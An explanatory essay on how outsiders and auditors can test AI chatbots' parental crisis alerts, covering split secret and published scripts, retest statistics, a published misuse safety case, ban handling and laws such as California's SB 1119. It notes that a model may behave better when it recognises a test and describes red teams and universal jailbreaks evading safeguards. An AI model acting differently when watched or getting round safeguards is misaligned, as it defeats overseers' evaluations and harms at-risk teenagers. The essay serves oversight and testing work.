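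If the testers keep every script secret, nobody else can check whether the scripts were fair. As a compromise, they can divide the scripts at random before the first test and publish only half. Suppose both halves produce alerts 60% of the time in the first test. A year later, the published scripts produce alerts 90% of the time and the secret ones still 60%. The company has improved its performance on the published scripts but probably not its protection of teenagers. If both halves rise to 90%, the improvement is more likely to be real.

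The AI may also recognise that it is being tested. This could affect ChatGPT's replies more than the alerts, which depend on separate detection software and human reviewers. Testers can reduce the risk by copying how teenagers write, including spelling mistakes and changes of subject, and by placing the crisis after days of ordinary conversation. They can also run a few scripts both with and without that history. If ChatGPT behaves much better without the history, the results of those runs are a poor guide to real use.

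### Retests after updates

A company can change its detector without announcing it, so a test result becomes less reliable over time. The company should repeat the full test before each update that could affect the safeguard, since only the company always knows when an update is coming. California seems to be moving this way. According to CalMatters' digest of SB 1119, a state bill on companion chatbots, the bill would require an assessment of the risks to children before the release of a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, starting on July 1, 2027. But a risk assessment isn't necessarily a live test, and a company might not consider a changed alert threshold substantial.

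Outsiders can look for unannounced changes with a small monthly test. Suppose the full test found alerts in 90% of severe episodes. Each month, testers run ten new severe scripts and repeat the full test if six or fewer produce an alert. If nothing has changed, a result that low will occur in about 1% of months. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the first monthly test has an 83% chance of detecting it. A fall to 80% would probably go unnoticed for months, because each test has only a 12% chance of detecting it.

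The safeguard can also get worse without an update. The UK AI Security Institute says outsiders can affect what a model can do by discovering new ways around safeguards. For parental alerts, a popular video might teach teenagers which words to avoid. New slang could also weaken the alerts, even if no one intends it to, so the monthly scripts should match how teenagers currently write.

### A company's response time

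When a retest finds a failure, the company needs time to fix it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out how much time an imaginary developer can take. The developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. The developer wants to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

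The developer first pays a red team, people who try to evade the safeguards, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. It records how long each answer takes them. Suppose that without safeguards, a novice who makes one request a day would have a 20% chance of success after 30 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same 20%, and many would give up first. For r requests at a rate of Q per day, with a total evasion time of E(r), the relationship is:

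chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

The developer calculates the expected harm per year by multiplying the number of attempts by the average chance of success, which accounts for how long different people persist, and by the damage from each success. It then subtracts the harm novices would cause without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds.

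Response time matters when safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues simulate the discovery of a universal jailbreak. The risk takes time to rise, because novices still need weeks or months to do harm. In their simulation, it passes the threshold after three months. The developer has committed to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, so it seems to have a margin of two months.

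Both periods are illustrative, and the researchers call the one month arbitrary. The method is still useful because it replaces a vague commitment to respond "quickly" with a deadline based on the harm. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month begins when the developer notices the rising risk. If the developer took ten weeks to notice, the repair would come more than a week too late.

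The researchers would keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks. That should shorten the delay, but the example's only evidence for the one-month response is the developer's own policy. A footnote offers a better idea, which is to practise the response in drills before release. A company could give a new jailbreak to one red team member, tell nobody else, and measure how long the staff take to notice and fix it. This would test the response live, and the result would be much stronger evidence than the policy.

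The researchers leave open the question of harms that happen quickly. A teenager's crisis is one example, because no company can repair a detector in the two hours between a message and an act of self-harm. Repair time still matters because it determines how many other families go without alerts. If 20 linked teenagers a week show acute distress and a fault stops every alert, taking a month to repair it would leave about 87 crises without an alert.

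### Safety and permission

No real teenager should take part in a test of crisis alerts, and no script should include a real person's name, school or address. The adults who play the teenagers need breaks and someone to talk to, because writing as a suicidal child for hours can be distressing.

The most serious practical danger is a false emergency call. When OpenAI launched the alerts, it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. If a test parent deliberately ignores OpenAI's messages, an ambulance might therefore go to a stranger's home. Someone should watch every parent account around the clock and immediately tell OpenAI about the test if a reviewer tries to call. The scripts should also leave out threats to other people, which OpenAI might report to the police.

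Tests also take up reviewers' time. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, and 140 fake emergencies in one afternoon could delay a real alert. Spreading them over ten weeks would mean two a day. An ethics committee should approve this schedule along with the scripts.

Testers risk being banned by the provider. Invented ages and names may break its terms, and dozens of accounts that talk about self-harm are likely to look suspicious. A ban would cut the test short and might discourage researchers who need the same provider for their other work.

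Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red team members but tells them when it would have done so, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. Another team tests how hard it is to return after a ban. The main test can therefore continue while still accounting for bans. The developer must know which accounts belong to testers, so this method can't be used in a covert test.

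A sealed list could solve this. The testers give a list of their accounts to a trusted third party, such as a university lawyer, and tell the provider only that a test will take place within the next six months. If the provider is about to ban an account or call the police, it asks the third party whether the account is on the list. The provider learns only about the accounts it asks about.

Researchers have also proposed a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws and follow published rules. AI companies would also need to promise not to ban testers' accounts. A voluntary promise is easy to introduce, but the company can write narrow rules or withdraw the promise after an embarrassing result. Legal protection would be more dependable, but it would need to exclude people who merely claim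 to be testing, perhaps by requiring a written plan, a prompt report to the provider and no use of real people's data.

### Who may test

Outside researchers can run a test without being invited and can publish what they find, but they see only what an ordinary user sees. Auditors hired by the company can examine logs, reviewers' decisions and response times, but they depend on the company for their fee, and their reports may stay private.

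SB 1119 would require independent audits of companion chatbots in California. The legislature passed the bill and named it Adam's Law, after a teenager who died in 2025. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September 2026 to protect children from AI chatbots, and SB 1119 appears to be among them. Auditors would send their findings to the state's attorney general. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, the audit reports would remain confidential, but the attorney general would publish an annual report starting in 2028. Parents might therefore learn that the industry's alerts often fail without learning which companies' alerts fail.

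The bill also shows why testers need the final wording of a promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June version that required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of certain harms. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* summarizes the passed bill and mentions no time limit. It describes notice to a parent after a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if the company knows that the child has self-harmed. Under that description, far fewer conversations would qualify. Even with the 12-hour limit, notice could have come too late for the teenager who planned to act at 10:00 that evening.

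The European Commission has the strongest powers. The AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so, and the detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. When choosing experts, it must consider whether they share ownership or management with a provider, and any contracts between them from at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

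These powers apply to models, however, and a parental alert is a product feature that also depends on detection software, a team of reviewers and a messaging service. Even with complete access to the model, the Commission's experts couldn't tell whether an alert reached a parent. It is unclear whether the Commission could use the same rules to test the rest of the system.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July 2026 version, which its sponsors have since revised, defined a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A small company with a companion chatbot built on someone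 else's model would generally fall outside that definition, although its users may need crisis alerts just as much.

Governments also have to decide whether to rely on private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently. This is a good argument for frontier models but a much weaker one for consumer safeguards, because researchers have already tested dozens of chatbots and character platforms, and new ones keep appearing.

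Audits and covert tests work best together, because a small covert test can check a large audit. Suppose an auditor with full access reports that 90% of severe episodes lead to an alert, and a university then runs 12 covert episodes of similar difficulty. If only seven produce an alert, the two results are hard to reconcile, because with a true rate of 90%, seven or fewer alerts would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The auditor would need to find out whether the company had treated the audited accounts differently or the safeguard had changed since the audit.
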